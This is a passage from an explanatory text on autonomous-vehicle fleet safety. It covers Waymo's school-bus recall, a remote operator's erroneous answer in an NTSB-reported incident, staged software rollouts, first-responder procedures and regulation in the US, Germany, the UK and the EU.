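Suspending a fleet also creates risks. Passengers may switch to cars with human drivers, who have more crashes. Cars already on the road need somewhere to go, because ordering a thousand of them to stop at once would create the kind of blockage that the suspension was meant to prevent.

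### The school-bus recall

An update is harder because it has to remove the fault itself. An August 2025 update introduced the fault that let Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses. According to its report to NHTSA, Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, and every affected car had the new software by the time the company filed the recall on 10 December.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had also asked for a simpler control, which was for Waymo to stop running when children usually get on and off buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email of 24 November, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its software now did better than human drivers around school buses.

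The violations continued, and Austin's count rose from 19 in the letter that NHTSA cited to 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) says the inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

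Even if most of the incidents happened after the fix, that doesn't prove the fix had no effect, because the period after it was longer. There were roughly 12 school weeks between the August update and the fix, and perhaps 35 between the fix and the new inquiry. If the fix had cut the weekly rate of incidents by 60%, there would still have been 14 after it for every 12 before.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If the incidents also stopped then, those after the November fix happened within about 13 school weeks, and the rate can hardly have dropped that winter. This assumes steady mileage and reporting. A car can also pass a bus without getting a citation, so incidents may have continued after March. The November fix was probably insufficient, and something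 later may have worked better.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how an empty Waymo approached a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The bus was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

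The car's first response was correct, and the human check made the outcome worse. Retraining the network would not have prevented this error. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so people at the scene were no more reliable.

A wrong "no" could kill a child, which is far worse than the wait of perhaps half a minute caused by a wrong "yes". Engineers could therefore let one agent keep a car stopped but require two to release it. If each agent wrongly answered "no" once in 100 times and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 10,000 times. The second agent would add much less protection if both watched the same poor video. Requiring two agents would also take more staff time, which is scarce in a power cut.

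### How to release an update

An update can improve a whole fleet overnight, whereas a human driver who learns to stop for school buses improves only their own driving. But an update can also introduce the same new fault in every machine.

Suppose a known fault causes one collision a month across the 50 supply vehicles. An update removes it, but has a 5% chance of adding a fault that would cause ten a month. Engineers would find the new fault and reverse the update after a month. The expected collisions in that month are:

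| | Update all 50 at once | Update 5 first |
|---|---|---|
| From the known fault | 0 | 0.9 |
| From a possible new fault | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **0.5** | **0.95** |

Updating every vehicle at once is better here because the known fault is urgent. For a routine update that fixes no known fault, the first row doesn't apply and the small trial is ten times safer. A trial with five vehicles can also miss a new fault. In this example, the five vehicles would average one collision a month between them, with a 37% chance of having none in a given month.

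A company can avoid most of this trade-off by suspending the affected service while it tries the update on a few vehicles. Austin's schools offered Waymo roughly this option, which would have meant giving up some morning and afternoon trips.

The update system also becomes part of the safety argument. In their template for change, Bloomfield and colleagues include a claim that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate, separate from the claims about the changes themselves. For the supply vehicles, that claim would cover, for example, what happens if the radio link fails halfway through an installation or if someone sends a false update.

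Fleet-wide stops and updates start only after somebody notices a problem. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, but this requirement doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In Austin, the evidence came from the school district, whose buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. A company that relied on crash reports alone might have learned of the fault only after a car injured a child.

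### Emergency crews and bystanders

Firefighters and paramedics often have to deal with driverless vehicles during emergencies. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with San Francisco's fire department. In a July 2026 letter quoted by The Star, NHTSA's administrator described "a clear pattern" of such interference and rejected the industry's practice of calling emergency scenes edge cases.

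Companies rely mainly on training and phone lines. Waymo said in December 2025 that it had trained more than 25,000 first responders. San Francisco firefighters can ask the company to move a stalled car, but a deputy chief told the hearing that they can't always get through and that remote staff sometimes can't move the car.

People can use a stop button on the outside of the vehicle without a phone. It could protect someone who is trapped, or a technician who isn't sure whether the vehicle is about to drive off. But it doesn't move a vehicle that is blocking a road, and anyone could press it as a prank. Rescuers also need a way to release the brakes. On a level road, pushing the 2,000 kg supply vehicle takes about 300 newtons with the brakes off, which two people can manage, but about 14,000 newtons with the wheels locked.

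The battery needs a separate procedure because a stop button doesn't discharge it. Crews need to know where the disconnect switch is and which cables stay live. Because there is no driver to tell them, this information has to be on the vehicle or in their training.

Keeping machines away from an emergency is better than moving them afterwards. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their alerts about areas to avoid. At the March hearing, the company's representative couldn't commit to doing so.

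### What the law requires

California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, requires companies to have a staffed phone line by 1 July 2026 on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The 53-minute wait during the power cut was more than 100 times that limit. A 30-second response helps with blocked roads but is too slow to prevent an imminent collision, since a vehicle at 10 m/s travels 300 metres in that time.

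At the federal level, NHTSA can investigate defects and oversee recalls. By August 2026 it had begun developing safety standards for driverless cars. San Francisco's mayor was by then supporting a bill that would require hotlines nationwide and a minimum standard for how emergency medical workers can move a robotaxi.

Germany has required a "technical supervisor" for driverless road vehicles since 2021. This person must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. The vehicle must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, licensed companies will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys without a driver. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

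Rajabally and Wylie explain that the UK's Workboat Code includes provisions on remote watchkeeping and radio links for uncrewed commercial vessels under 24 metres. It remains the relevant code in UK waters until an international code for autonomous ships becomes mandatory.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as autonomous farm and warehouse vehicles but not ordinary road vehicles. Where relevant, it requires a "supervisory function", which it defines as remote, non-permanent surveillance. The supervisor must receive an alert when a dangerous situation exists or is impending, and the machine must not be able to run in autonomous mode if the function is off.

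The regulation also limits the supervisor to commands that stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The system must accept these commands only if the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. This should keep someone in a distant office from starting a machine while a technician is in front of it. It wouldn't by itself have prevented the near miss in Western Australia, where two mine trucks drove off as workers were about to board, because nobody had commanded those trucks to start.
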